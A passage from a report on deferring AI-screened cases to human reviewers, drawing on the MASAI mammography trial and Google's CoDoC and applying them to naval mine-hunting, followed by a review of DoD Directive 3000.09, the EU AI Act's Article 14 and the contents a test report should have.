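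According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, earlier results from the trial showed 44 percent less reading work and 29 percent more detected cancers, without more false positives. If workload means the number of readings, ordinary screening takes 200 readings per 100 women, while screening with AI took about 112, one for each woman and a second for about 12 of them. The saving could not exceed 50 percent, because a human still had to read every woman's scan at least once.

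The trial also does not show which of the software's two functions helped. The marks on the image could have improved detection while the reduction to one reader made it slightly worse, or the radiologists might have concentrated more on the examinations with high risk scores. To separate these effects, the trial would have needed a third group, in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the marks. This group would have corresponded to the aided operator in the four-way comparison.

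MASAI gives a navy good evidence that a risk score can direct extra human attention to the cases that need it. For example, a mine-hunting system could have one operator review every contact and send the riskiest ones to a second. Suppose this arrangement and one in which two operators review every contact both miss 12 percent of mines, and the navy will accept a miss rate at most five percentage points higher. A test with an 80 percent chance of showing that the risk-based arrangement is non-inferior, at the usual 5 percent significance level, would need about 520 mines for each arrangement. Using the same mines for both can reduce this number.

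### CoDoC and decisions without a human

CoDoC, a program from Google researchers, leaves some medical decisions to the AI alone. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. The program learns from past cases with an AI system's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. It finds the scores at which clinicians have been more reliable than the AI, and defers new cases with those scores to clinicians.

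On past mammograms from a UK screening programme, CoDoC produced 25 percent fewer false positives than two readers with a third to settle disagreements, without missing more cancers. It cut the clinicians' workload by 66 percent because some cases had no human reader. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5 to 15 percent for three of the five commercial AI systems tested, again without missing more cases.

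The study compares the AI alone, the clinicians alone and deferral on the same patients, which is most of the four-way comparison. It also uses the clinicians' actual decisions on the deferred cases, so it avoids assuming 95 percent accuracy where the true figure is 75 percent.

However, the study is retrospective, and the clinicians had made those decisions in their ordinary work, when they read all the cases. Nobody worked through a list of deferred cases, so the results don't include the effects of such a list on attention, anchoring or fatigue. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment with animal photographs, telling people that the classifier had deferred changed their accuracy by 3.5 points. A change of that size in either direction could noticeably alter CoDoC's advantage.

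A navy could run the same kind of study before it books any ship time, provided it has records of operators who judged every contact without help. It would also need to know whether the contacts they called clutter really were clutter, which ordinary surveys rarely establish but exercises with planted targets do. If deferral does no better than the operators or the classifier alone, there is little reason to test it at sea. If it does better, the navy would still need to test it with operators who see only the deferred contacts.

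### What written rules require

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every decision, and it sets no maximum miss rate. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, such as a vehicle that only takes sonar images, but it may cover a system that finds and destroys mines in one trip.

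The testing rules described in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* are still a sensible model. Systems must work as anticipated in realistic conditions against an adapting enemy, and they must be tested again if the way they operate changes, for example because of machine learning. For a classifier that retrains on operators' labels every week, a retesting rule like this would make testing the slowest part of the cycle.

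The current text dates from January 2023 but may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. That deadline passed on 3 September. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and argued that it should tighten the definitions, because people often confuse semi-autonomous and operator-supervised systems with fully autonomous ones.

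Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. They must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Deferral alone would not satisfy this, because the operator must also be able to step in when the classifier is confidently wrong. Under the new dates, the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a purely naval mine-hunting system does not have to comply with Article 14.

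### What a test report should contain

Neither text prescribes a four-way comparison, so a navy has to ask for one in its contract with the supplier. Before release, the test report should give:

- the versions of the detector and classifier, the sonar settings, the deferral score and the threshold, with confirmation that the developer fixed all of them before the test;
- the number of surveys, the kinds of seabed, the number and types of planted mines, and the share of contacts that were mines;
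- how the testers established the truth about contacts that the system called clutter;
- misses and false alarms for all four arrangements, with confidence intervals, counting mines that the detector never marked;
- the operator's minutes in each arrangement, and how long the answers took to reach the vehicle;
- the operators' accuracy on all contacts, on the deferred contacts when they judged everything unaided, and on the deferred contacts when they saw only those;
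- the number of operators, their experience, and the results of the best and worst of them;
- separate results for each type of mine and seabed, including the combinations with too few mines to support a conclusion;
- what the vehicle does with deferred contacts if no operator answers, and the misses and false alarms that result.

A full test after every update would take too long if updates arrive weekly. The unaided operators' answers make a shorter one possible. If the new classifier defers 30 contacts that the old one decided by itself, the developer can look up how often the operators were right on those 30 and calculate the new total of errors. After each update, the report should therefore give:

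- misses and false alarms of the new classifier on the fixed test set, with a list of the mines that the old version found and the new one misses;
- the new threshold, the share of contacts deferred, and the contacts that entered or left the deferred set;
- the combined error rate, calculated from the operators' stored answers on the new deferred set;
- the errors that audits have found since the last report;
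- a comparison with the first released version as well as the previous one, because five updates that each miss one percentage point more mines add up to five points;
- whether the update requires a new test with operators, under a limit set in advance, such as a change in more than a fifth of the deferred set or any change to the operator's screen.
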